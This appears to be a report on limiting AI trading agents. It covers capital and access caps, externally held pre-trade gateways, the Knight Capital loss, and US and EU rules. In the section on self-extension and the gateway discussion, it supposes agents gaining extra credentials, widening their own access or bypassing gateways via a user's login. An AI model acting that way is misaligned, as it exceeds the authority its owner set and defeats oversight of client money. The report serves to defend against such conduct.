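# Governing autonomous financial systems: limits on capital, limits on self-extension, and human investment oversight

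## What is an autonomous financial system, and where can limits be placed in it?

An autonomous financial system is software that researches investments, places orders or moves money, with a learned model choosing at least some of the steps. Banks and brokers have automated parts of this work for decades, mostly with code written by hand. Newer systems use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can read a company report, assess it and send an order to a broker without human approval. Governing such a system means setting limits on what information the model may access, how much money it may commit and how far it may change itself, and enforcing those limits with rules the model cannot rewrite.

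In this report, the AI component is the part of the system whose outputs come from a learned model, as distinct from the ordinary code around it. An agent is an AI component that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, and a tool is any function or service it can call, such as a price feed, a program that runs code, or a gateway for orders. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes how an agent breaks its goal into sub-tasks, picks tools for them, looks at the intermediate results and revises its approach. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard first developed by the AI company Anthropic. A broker that supports MCP publishes a list of requests an agent may make, such as for the current holdings or the status of an order. The customer logs in on the broker's own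 page, so the password never goes to the AI company.

### The path of one order

Suppose a customer puts $20,000 into an account for an agent to run, with a mandate to hold shares in large US companies, put no more than 10% of the account into any one of them, and reduce a holding when the company's prospects get worse. An institution would put such instructions in an investment policy statement (IPS), which sets its objectives, permitted assets and risk limits. Ordinary code can check the customer's 10% limit, but deciding whether a company's prospects have got worse takes judgment, which the customer has left to the model.

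The agent first gathers data, using ordinary code to fetch price feeds, company filings and the broker's list of holdings. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides such systems into four layers (data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control). In this scheme, the data layer aligns timestamps, tracks where each item came from and controls access. But the model chooses which feeds to query and which documents to read, so it shapes the trade before any analysis begins.

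The model does most of its work during analysis. Suppose the account holds 40 shares of a chip maker at $50 each, worth $2,000 or exactly 10% of the account, and the company has just reported falling orders. The agent reads the report, may run a forecasting model or an optimiser as a tool, and sets a target of 20 shares. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calculates the order by subtracting the actual holding from the target holding. Here, 20 − 40 = −20, so the agent needs to sell 20 shares.

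The agent writes this up as a proposed order to sell 20 shares at $49.50 or better, with a reason attached. Gong's name for such a proposal is a decision object, and so far it has committed no money. What reaches the market is a separate quantity, which Gong writes as

q = Λ(D; A, S)

where D is the decision object, q is the action that results, and Λ stands for the approvals, limits and checks in between. A measures how far the agent may act without human approval, and S how well supervisors can observe and intervene. Two firms can run agents that make identical recommendations and end up with very different trades.

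Much of Λ can be ordinary code. Its central part is the pre-trade control, which can block an order before it reaches a market. This control is deterministic, meaning that the same order under the same version of the rules always gets the same result. In the example, it might apply three tests: the order must be worth less than $1,500 (20 × $49.50 = $990, which passes), the price must be within 5% of the last trade, and the account must own the shares it is selling. These tests can catch a mistake without assessing chip makers. If the model had mistakenly written 200 shares, the order would have failed the value test at $9,900 and the ownership test because the account has only 40 shares.

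These tests can set hard or soft limits. A hard limit blocks the action, and neither the agent nor the trader can override it. A soft limit lets the order through if someone flags and justifies the breach. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision in the EU, treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The accounting firm Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* adds that the checks should be cumulative, because otherwise a large order can pass as a string of small ones. Soft limits were reasonable for trading desks staffed by people. If an agent trades alone overnight, either the order waits until a person is available or the agent justifies the breach itself, which leaves the limit with little effect.

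After the order passes the pre-trade control, ordinary code can handle the rest. The broker's systems choose a venue and may split a large order into smaller ones. The exchange matches the sale against waiting bids. Settlement then swaps the shares for cash, on the next business day for US stocks. If only 12 of the 20 shares sell at $49.50, the account still holds 28, and the agent's next decision has to start from 28 rather than the 20 it aimed to have left.

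The last part of the system is the audit trail, which lets an outsider reconstruct what the system did, under whose authority and under which rules. Ordinary code can log the data requests, the proposed order, each verdict and the fills. The log can also include the model's explanation, but that explanation is itself model output and may not accurately describe the reasons for the order.

Crypto trading can skip several of these stages. A wallet holds the cryptographic keys that sign transactions, and an agent with access to those keys can deal directly with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, without a broker. Zhu and Cai treat these markets separately from shares because crypto trades around the clock and because other parties can profit by reordering blockchain transactions before they go through. The missing broker matters most for setting limits, because without one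 the pre-trade control has to be in the wallet or the contract.

### Algorithmic trading and agentic trading

Computers already determine a large share of orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes professional trading without algorithms as now an exception. *The Agentic ETF* (2026) cites an industry estimate that algorithms account for about 89% of global trading volume, though such estimates depend heavily on what is counted.

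In traditional, rule-based trading, a person or a fixed model might decide to sell 100,000 shares by the close, and an algorithm then sells them in small pieces to stay near the day's volume-weighted average price. In other cases, the code contains the whole strategy, such as buying when an indicator crosses a set level. In both cases, someone wrote the strategy down, and the firm can test it against past data and hypothetical crises before trading with it.

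*The Agentic ETF* defines agentic trading as a process in which an autonomous software agent reads the state of the market, reasons over mixed data, forms an investment decision and executes it, on a recurring schedule and without a human approving each trade. The agent can revise its thesis as conditions change, and it uses the slicing algorithm as one of its tools. Gong describes this as the latest stage in a progression in which finance first automated rules, then predictions (such as a credit score or a volatility forecast, which a person still had to act on), and now whole workflows. The stages overlap, and one firm may use all three in a single trade.

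Products on sale blur the distinction further. When the broker Interactive Brokers announced its autonomous trading service in October 2026, it gave this sample instruction: "Each morning, trim any position above 10% of my portfolio back to 8%." A few lines of conventional code could do that. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the standing instructions customers of the broker Robinhood give an agent can include running overnight "to look for opportunities while you sleep", which doesn't specify a strategy. Both products are labelled agentic, but only the trimming instruction lets an examiner know in advance what the orders should look like.

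By contrast, the EU definition that ESMA applies treats trading as algorithmic if a computer automatically determines any parameter of an order, such as whether to start it, its timing, its price or its quantity. This holds even if a trader must authorise every order. An algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is not covered, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. So an agent that fills in "20 shares at $49.50" meets the definition even if a person approves the order, but one that only writes research memos does not.

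In the same briefing, ESMA expects every algorithmic strategy to be testable and distinguishable from the firm's others. Firms must test a strategy before deployment and again after any material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter the strategy's behaviour, its risk profile or its compliance with the rules. Firms must also approve and record each such change. ESMA's examples include new decision rules, new markets, a different data supplier and retraining a machine-learning component, and it warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. The briefing is non-binding guidance on binding rules. Those rules suit a written strategy better than an agent, which may choose different tools and reach a different thesis from one day to the next without any change to its code. A tester can sample the agent's behaviour but has no written strategy to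 inspect. A firm can still fix which data the agent can reach, which orders the controls will pass, and which parts of itself the agent is free to alter.

### What it may see, commit and become

Limits on access determine which accounts, documents and data feeds the component can read. Read access carries risk even when no money moves, because a full list of someone's holdings and past trades is valuable to other people.

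Limits on capital govern what the component may commit. A well-made capital permission is a stated right to commit money, bounded by amount, instrument, venue, time and purpose. "May trade up to $5,000 a day" doesn't specify the instrument, venue or purpose. The amount also needs a definition. A common one is gross exposure, the total value of long and short positions added together. A short position is a sale of borrowed shares, which gains if the price falls. An account that is long $60,000 and short $40,000 has a net exposure of $20,000 but a gross exposure of $100,000. The gross figure is a better guide to the losses if both sides go wrong at once.

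Limits on self-extension govern any change by which the component adds to its own tools, code, instructions, sub-agents, credentials or capital. Researchers deliberately build trading agents that do some of this. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, uses the term "structural self-evolution" for agents that change their own strategy code, organisation or update procedures, and distinguishes them from agents that only store memories and reflect on them within a fixed design. The distinction is also useful for governance, although stored memories can still greatly change how an agent with a fixed design behaves.

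A system can be strict about one of these and lax about another. In the standard connection that Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes, the AI cannot commit any capital, because the client reviews and submits every order, but it can read positions, cash balances, past transactions and linked accounts. The autonomous version raises the capital limit from zero to the contents of an "AI Partition", a compartment of the account that the client funds with cash. There the AI may trade eligible shares and options but may not borrow or sell short. The broker does not control self-extension in either version. The client brings the AI, the supported applications include coding agents such as Claude Code, and the company states that it does not control the AI platforms. The disclosures on the same page also warn that browser-based agents have full control of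 the account "without any controls or limits", so the partition does not restrict an agent that uses the customer's own login.

Self-extension can also undo the other limits. An agent that installs a new data connector widens its own access, and one that obtains a second set of credentials may raise its effective capital limit without changing the written one.

### Who uses these systems, and how much they delegate

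The Cambridge survey found that 52% of financial firms were using agentic AI in some form by early 2026, with 29% running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. Fintech companies were ahead of traditional institutions, 57% to 45%, but most of that gap was in pilots. For more mature use, the figures were 25% and 23%. These numbers cover agents of every kind, and the most common uses of AI in the survey were internal, such as process automation and software engineering, so the 52% is not the share of firms that let an agent trade.

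Figures on delegated authority are older. In a survey published as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the UK's conduct regulator asked how autonomous each use of AI was. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions and a further 55% involved some automated decision-making. Most of the models were used for low-stakes tasks. The UK Government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says that an updated survey is under way. It is badly needed, since the 2024 answers predate most of the products described here.

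Gong expects asset managers and banks to use bounded autonomy, in which agents gather signals, prepare orders and review completed trades, while people approve the important decisions. He rates the likely autonomy as low to medium in portfolio management, where managers owe clients a legal duty of care, and medium in trading, within narrow mandates. He bases this April 2026 forecast on institutions' incentives and legal constraints rather than on data about what they do. The forecast is plausible for institutions with fiduciary duties and risk departments.

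Retail brokers have moved faster. NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We’re Excited for in 2027* found that the agents at two US brokers, Public and Robinhood, could automate whole strategies from a written prompt, while Cash App's could place only single trades. Roberts adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents through MCP. The sums are still small. Robinhood's customers held just over $250 million in agentic accounts in October, or about one dollar in 1,600 of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language transcript of its earnings call. One could still describe this as bounded autonomy, but the limit may now be the size of the account rather than the customer's approval of each trade.

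Some of the largest firms limit access by outside agents. Charles Schwab, with $13.3 trillion in client assets, blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as its customers, and JPMorgan Chase also restricts them (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). Schwab plans an MCP connection that would let an outside model read balances and research but not move money.

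Crypto wallets are at the other extreme, because an agent that holds the keys can do anything the keys authorize. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), which covers agents that pay one another over blockchains, also settles on bounded autonomy, but as something engineers still have to build. Its requirements include identifying each agent, tying it to a responsible person or firm, limiting what its wallet can spend and keeping evidence for auditors. Brokers provide at least some of these safeguards for their customers.

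## Why should limits be enforced outside the component that trades?

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its programs sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. The program contained no AI, but the case is relevant to AI because the check that should have stopped the program was part of the program itself, and when that check failed, no other control blocked the orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

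### How Knight lost the money

The program was an order router. It took "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's systems and filled them by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had used a counter to add up the shares traded and stop the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

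In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes/no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

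On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Knight got 4 million executions in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, for more than 397 million shares. This left it about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74.

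Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, so flagged orders began to activate Power Peg there too. The trading also affected other investors, as the price moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

### The controls that did not stop it

Knight had controls upstream of the router, but none that compared the orders leaving it with the orders entering it. Such a check can catch an error without diagnosing the fault. If a customer asked for 1,000 shares and Knight has already bought 1,000, any further child order is a mistake.

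Knight also capped the price of each order at 9.5% beyond the best quote in the market. The cap didn't apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened and were bound for the opening auction. Even where the cap did apply, it could not have stopped a large number of orders at ordinary prices.

The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account with a gross position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Gross positions reached $6.65 billion ($3.5 billion plus $3.15 billion), about 3,300 times the limit. If they had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, at roughly $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. The eventual loss was about 7% of the gross positions, and the same percentage loss on a $2 million position would have been $140,000. This is only a rough guide to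 what a working limit would have saved, since the account also held positions from other sources, but the actual loss was thousands of times larger.

Knight's main risk monitor relied entirely on people watching it. It showed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the people watching had to know them already. It also ran late when volume was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

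From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, because it already shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. It had no similar control linking its firm-wide capital to the orders it sent.

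A language model would fail for different reasons than a forgotten flag, but a check on outgoing orders works the same way for both. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, its enforcement official Daniel Hawke similarly argued that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

### SEC Rule 15c3-5

A rule against this kind of failure was already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and Knight's $12 million penalty was the first under it. One worry behind the rule was "naked" access, in which a broker let customers send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name. In its adopting release, the SEC (2010) imagined a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

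The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject apparent errors, such as orders with an implausible price or size and likely duplicates. Other controls cover legal compliance, for example by blocking trades in securities that a customer is not allowed to buy.

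The SEC required the financial checks to be automatic and to run before the trade. The checks must also count orders entered rather than orders executed, because exposure can build up faster than execution reports arrive. A broker may discount orders that are unlikely to execute if it has a reasonable model for doing so.

The rule puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly and be the only party able to adjust them in real time. The reason given in 2010 was that a customer who controlled the checks would in effect be policing itself. Customers may add tighter limits, but the broker cannot rely on them. The broker may buy its risk software from an exchange or another outside supplier, provided the supplier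 is independent of the customer and the broker keeps control of the settings.

Exclusive control has one narrow exception. A broker may transfer specific compliance checks, but not financial ones, to a customer that is also a registered broker. That customer must be better placed to run them because it is closer to the final client and has better access to the client's trading information. The transfer requires a thorough review and a written contract, and the first broker remains responsible. SEC staff add that the customer must not be trading for its own account and that affiliates get no special treatment.

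Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 its chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed.

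SEC staff apply the rule to all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them, so it covers an agent's orders for US shares. But it mainly protects the broker and the market. If a customer has $20,000 in cash, a broker's credit threshold won't necessarily stop an agent from putting all of it into one company, so the customer's own 10% limit needs a separate check. The rule also doesn't cover futures contracts, and an agent trading from its own crypto wallet may have no broker.

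### Instructions and gateways

The SEC's objection to customers policing themselves also applies to agents. When an agent's instructions include a limit such as "no more than 10% in any one company", the model processes it alongside the news, account data and other input. The limit holds only if the model interprets it correctly, follows it and does the arithmetic correctly. The 2026 paper *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* describes prompts as a brittle last guardrail, because the same fallible reasoner has to interpret the task and enforce its own limits.

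A gateway is a separate program that holds the only trading credentials. The agent sends it a proposed order, and the gateway either submits the order to the broker or refuses it. The agent can still propose to put half the account into one stock, but it cannot buy the shares itself. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026), which covers crypto trading, calls the model's output "untrusted intent" until it has passed such a gateway.

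Lobstar Wilde, a crypto agent whose builder told it to "make no mistakes", is an extreme case of relying on instructions. Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that in February 2026 the agent tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent its entire holdings, about $250,000 by its own account. A gateway that capped transfers at, say, $100 would have blocked the payment.

Most breaches are probably more ordinary than that. Suppose the $20,000 account holds $1,500 of a retailer's shares and has an unfilled order for another $500. The agent tries to buy $500 more. If it leaves out the open order, it calculates $1,500 + $500 = $2,000, exactly the 10% limit, and goes ahead. If both orders fill, the holding is $2,500, or 12.5%. A gateway that counts open orders would reject the new order.

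In *LiveMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind when they gave five models hard trading limits as instructions. The models traded for about 30 days in April and May 2026, at live prices but without real money, while a separate program checked each decision. The share of decisions that passed the hard rules ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many breaches of the single-holding limit happened because the models incorrectly added up existing positions, new orders and price changes, not because they ignored the rule.

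DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, about 5.7%, but their pass rates were 88% and 68%, so profits did not show which model failed more often. Stronger models released since then may well make fewer mistakes. But an agent that follows a limit on 99.9% of its orders and sends 1,000 orders a day still breaches it about once a day.

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) compared a written reminder with a gate that rejects orders. They asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to act as a market maker in a simulated market, continuously offering to buy and sell the same asset. In 10 of 30 sessions, it traded with itself because a new order matched one of its own waiting orders. A one-sentence reminder about conduct cut this to 2 sessions in 30. A gate that rejected such orders necessarily cut it to zero, but this doesn't show that the model's conduct improved, since it still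 attempted them and the gate rejected orders 16 times for this reason. With the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which rarely traded with itself, the reminder reduced successful trading and had no detectable benefit.

Many trading systems that people can buy or download for free do not enforce limits outside the model. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 26 AI systems for trading options, 22 of which could place orders. Only 10 of those 22 enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model, including 3 of the 8 interfaces provided by brokers. The study relied on public code and documents and counted undocumented checks as absent, so the true number may be higher. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found no academic design that fully described hard limits outside the model, which puts these designs below the standard already expected of ordinary trading algorithms.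 In its simulation of 400 agents, combining hard limits with a fast path for predefined safety actions removed the crashes that the agents had caused or amplified.

### When a gateway works as a constraint

Every route to the market has to pass through the gateway, because an agent that can also use the customer's own login in a browser can bypass it. The position of the check also matters. Knight's checks came before the router, so they could not catch orders that the router created. Wang and Saxena found a similar gap at the broker Webull. Its agent software includes limits on the value and quantity of orders, but neither of the two functions that validate option orders calls them. Knight's $2 million limit was likewise not connected to the orders it should have blocked.

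The agent must also be unable to change the gateway, its settings or its credentials. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that ran on a practice account from August 2026. Every order passes through a gate in ordinary code, and only the human operator can change the caps and keys. Wang and Saxena describe a weaker design at the broker tastytrade, where an order needs a token from a trial run. The agent requests the token and redeems it within 60 seconds, so the check confirms that the agent's two calls match, but no one else has looked at the order.

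An agent can safely have some say over its limits if it can only tighten them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* describes a design in which the owner sets the maximum and any agent-specific policy can only narrow it, though its tests covered access to data, not trading. Using a model to write the limits is riskier. Xia and colleagues warn that having a model translate a written policy into limits introduces unpredictability into a layer that is supposed to be deterministic. Most of that problem goes away if a person tests the translated rule and then freezes it, because the model then has no part in judging individual orders.

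Finally, the gateway must refuse an order when it lacks the data to check it. Checking a 10% limit requires the current holdings, the open orders and a recent price. The gateway has to get these from the broker or the market, because if it relies on the agent's figure for the holdings and that figure is wrong, the check will be wrong too. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, uses only real tool results and what the user has written, never the model's claims. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), on agents that trade in prediction markets, describes a module that also rejects orders based on stale data.

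Missing data can let an order past a limit unnoticed. In many programming languages, any comparison with an invalid number returns false. If the price feed returns an invalid number, the check for whether the order exceeds the limit returns false, and the order passes. Zhang reports that AllPath's feed once returned an invalid previous closing price, which AllPath's code caught.

Refusing every doubtful order can trap the owner in a losing position, so AllPath exempts orders that close an option position from its value caps. The exemption is sensible but has to be narrow, because a sale reduces risk only up to the number of shares or contracts the account holds. Selling more than that opens a short position, so the gateway still has to check the account's holdings before it allows a closing order.

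### Are fixed rules too crude, or too buggy?

A fixed rule will sometimes block a good trade. In Nandi and colleagues' simulation, the gate cut the volume that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. The gate eliminated the model's trades with itself, but only 16 of its 89 rejections were for that reason. Another 63 came from a separate rule against placing orders at too many price levels.

A limit's effect depends on its size as well as on the type of rule. The same study tested conventional trading programs under a cap on waiting orders. When the cap was twice the quantity normally available at the best prices, programs working through a large order were almost unaffected. When the cap was equal to that quantity, large market makers could hardly trade. Results like these are a reason to size limits carefully and measure what they block, but they don't show that the model would do better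 if it enforced the limits itself.

Evidence from live trading on fixed rules is mixed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of trading by two fleets of agents that managed capital. A two-line rule with preset exits did better than every exit policy that relied on discretion. But the same systems used a slider that fixed leverage, the amount of exposure per dollar of capital, while market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7. The paper lists this failure to adjust for volatility among the sources of losses. It proposes scaling leverage to measured volatility in the tool that the agent calls, which would replace the crude rule with a better one in ordinary code.

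The objection about bugs is harder to answer because ordinary code caused Knight's disaster. Deterministic software repeats its mistakes reliably, and Knight's did so for 45 minutes. Knight had no second, independent check on the orders its router sent. A gateway can also have bugs, but it can be far smaller than the system it checks, and a bad order gets through only if the trading component and the gateway both fail on it.

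Bugs in limits are easy to miss, because a limit that can never block anything looks just like one that nobody has reached. In Zhang's example from AllPath, one strategy allowed further purchases while the position's weight was below 12, meaning 12%. The system stored weights as decimals, so even a position that filled the whole account would have a weight of 1, and the cap could never take effect. The practical defence is to test the gateway with orders it should refuse, including repeated orders and orders with missing data, and to repeat these tests after every change. A review like Knight's, which confirms that existing controls work, won't find a control that is missing.

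The model found AllPath's faulty cap during its nightly review, and the operator approved the correction. So models can help enforce limits, as long as they don't have final authority over an order. One of the systems that Wang and Saxena scored, a small project from a programming contest, applies this in its order path. Ordinary code first selects the trades within the limits, and the model can then only reject them.

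## How are limits on capital and trading calculated?

A gateway can only enforce numerical limits that someone has set. For most of these limits, the owner starts with a loss they could bear and converts it into a cap on something ordinary code can measure before a trade, such as the value of an order.

Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) contains the EU's standard list of these caps. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must check every order against a price collar (a permitted range of prices), a maximum value and a maximum volume (the number of shares or contracts). They must also cap the number of messages they send to an exchange, count how often a strategy repeats, limit their market and credit risk, and block orders in anything a trader lacks permission to trade. Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order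 entry*, an entry in a legal database, lists no changes to the text since it took effect on 3 January 2018. ESMA still treated these checks as the required set in its February 2026 briefing.

Article 15 sets no numerical limits. Each firm chooses its own based on its capital, strategy, risk tolerance and experience, so a firm can run every required check and still set its limits too high to stop anything.

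The table below gives settings for a hypothetical account that trades shares in large US companies. The owner has put in $2.5 million and lets the agent borrow up to another $2.5 million.

| Limit | Example setting | Failure it stops | In Article 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | $300,000, and 1% of the stock's average daily volume | A slip of the keyboard or a confusion of units | Yes |
| Price collar | Within 3% of the last trade and 5% of the opening price | Buying far above the market or selling far below it | Yes |
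| Position and concentration | $330,000 in any one company | One company's bad news sinking the account | Under general risk limits |
| Gross exposure | $5 million, including open orders | Unwanted positions piling up | Under general risk limits |
| Leverage and borrowing | Gross exposure at most twice the owner's money | A lender forcing a sale | Under general risk limits |
| Turnover | $20 million a day | Buying and selling the same shares over and over | No, though the cap on repeats comes close |
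| Message rate | 60 a minute | A loop that floods the broker with requests | Yes |
| Daily loss and drawdown | $60,000 in a day, or 10% below the account's peak | Losses that build up while every order looks normal | Not by name |
| Instruments and venues | 500 listed shares, one broker | The wrong ticker, or a product the owner never meant to hold | Instruments yes, venues in Article 8 |
| Withdrawals | None, except to the owner's bank account | Money leaving without a trade | No |

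### From an acceptable loss to a cap

Suppose the owner will accept a loss of $100,000 from a malfunction, and assumes that prices could move 2% against the account before anyone can close its positions. The cap on gross exposure is then

G = L / m = $100,000 / 0.02 = $5 million

where L is the acceptable loss and m is the adverse move.

Suppose the account has a $5 million limit, holds $4.2 million of shares and has another $0.6 million of buy orders waiting in the market. The agent proposes to buy $0.3 million more. A check that counts only existing holdings gets a total of $4.5 million and allows the order. A check that also counts the open orders gets $5.1 million and blocks it, because the account has room for only $0.2 million more. Article 15 requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it, whereas Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades.

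Open sell orders need more care, because they may never fill. If the agent offers $0.5 million of its shares for sale, that frees no room under the cap until somebody buys them. A large enough sell order can also leave the account short. So for each stock, a cautious gateway works out the largest position that the waiting orders could produce:

exposure = price × max(|h + b|, |h − s|)

Here h is the number of shares held, b the number in open buy orders and s the number in open sell orders. If an account holds 100 shares and has open orders to buy 50 and sell 250, it could end up anywhere from 150 shares long to 150 short, so the gateway counts 150. The account's gross exposure is the sum of the results for every stock. This method is strict on market makers, who post many orders and expect few to fill, so they may need the discount that the US market access rule allows for orders unlikely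 to fill.

### Turnover, daily loss and drawdown

A cap on gross exposure doesn't limit how often an agent buys and sells. The agent can buy $5 million of shares, sell them all and start again without its exposure passing $5 million. Each round costs money, because buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive and there may be fees. If trading costs 0.05% of the value traded, capping turnover (purchases plus sales) at $20 million a day limits trading costs to $20 million × 0.0005 = $10,000 a day.

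That figure covers only trading costs. With $20 million of turnover, the agent can buy and sell a full $5 million portfolio twice, and prices could fall 2% each time while it holds the portfolio. Starting the day with no positions, it could lose 2 × $100,000 + $10,000 = $210,000 without breaching either cap. This is more than double what the owner meant to risk, which is the main reason to add a daily loss limit.

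A loss limit has to trigger before losses reach the maximum acceptable amount, since they can keep growing while someone closes the positions. If that maximum is $100,000, a limit of $60,000 leaves room for $40,000 in further losses during closing, or 0.8% of a $5 million portfolio. The limit also has to count paper losses on shares the agent still holds. Otherwise an agent could stay under the limit by never selling shares that had fallen.

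Slow losses can stay under a daily limit indefinitely. If the account loses 1% a day, its daily loss never comes near $60,000, but after ten days the account is down 9.6%. A drawdown limit caps the fall from the account's highest value, so a 10% limit would trigger on the eleventh day.

The 0.05% trading cost is an assumption. Zhu and Cai point out that trading costs depend on the investor's size, share of the market's volume, urgency and venue. At 0.5%, which is plausible for a thinly traded stock, the same turnover cap would allow $100,000 of trading costs a day. Research on trading agents often omits such details. Of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues counted as tested under closed-loop market conditions, 47 reported explicit transaction costs and 47 specified how orders execute. Without those details, nobody else can reproduce the calculations above for a system, even if it has a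 turnover cap.

### Concentration and leverage

A 2% move might be a fair assumption for a broad portfolio over an hour or so, but a single company's shares can fall 30% overnight after bad results. With the same $100,000 budget, the cap on any one company is $100,000 / 0.30, or about $330,000. A full $5 million portfolio then needs at least 16 companies. If all 16 make computer chips, their shares may well fall together, so owners often also cap the amount invested in each industry and country.

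A percentage limit also has to specify what it is a percentage of. For this account, 10% of the owner's money is $250,000, while 10% of the portfolio is $500,000 if the account borrows the maximum allowed.

At two times leverage, where gross exposure is twice the owner's money, a 2% fall costs the owner 4%. At five times, a 20% fall wipes out the owner's money, though the lender will usually force a sale before that. Leverage can also rise without any trading. If the $5 million portfolio falls by 4% to $4.8 million, the owner's share drops from $2.5 million to $2.3 million and leverage rises from 2 to 2.09. The account is now over its limit, even though the gateway had no order to refuse. A workable rule here is to block further purchases but still allow sales of shares the account owns.

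### Checks on each order

Article 15 requires both a maximum value and a maximum volume. A value check needs a price, which may be missing or wrong, but a check on the number of shares works without one. A value limit also works poorly for very cheap shares. At 10 cents each, $300,000 buys 3 million shares, which could be several days' trading in a small company. ESMA accepts that a check may not suit every instrument, but it expects the firm to justify leaving it out.

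The EU price collar applies both to each order and over a period of time. Suppose that, starting from the opening price, an agent buys ten times and pays 1% more than the previous trade each time. Every order is well within a 3% collar around the last trade, but the tenth is 10.5% above the opening price. Comparing each order with the opening price as well would stop this after a few purchases.

In May 2018, Citigroup's London-based trading firm lost $2.7 million after sending an order with no price limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, describes how a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from a rival bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase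 in two and sent an unpriced order for 2 million shares into the closing auction, but didn't notice the rejected sale until the auction had ended. The purchase pushed the price up, and the price fell back the next morning. A price limit would have reduced the damage, but the size limit helped to cause it, because it blocked both halves of a harmless trade and staff resubmitted only one. When two orders are meant to offset each other, the gateway should pass both or neither.

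Message limits count new orders, changes and cancellations. They matter for agents because an agent that gets no confirmation from the broker may keep resending its order. Article 15 also requires a throttle, which disables a trading system after a preset number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. ESMA adds that firms should compare the running total of an algorithm's small orders with the original large order, a check that Knight did not have.

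Limits on instruments work best as a list of what the agent may trade, since new products keep appearing. These limits also protect the other limits. Some listed funds aim for three times an index's daily return, and a simple gateway treats them like any other share. An agent with $5 million in such a fund has borrowed nothing and stayed within its gross cap, but it would lose about $300,000 if the index fell 2% in a day.

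### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

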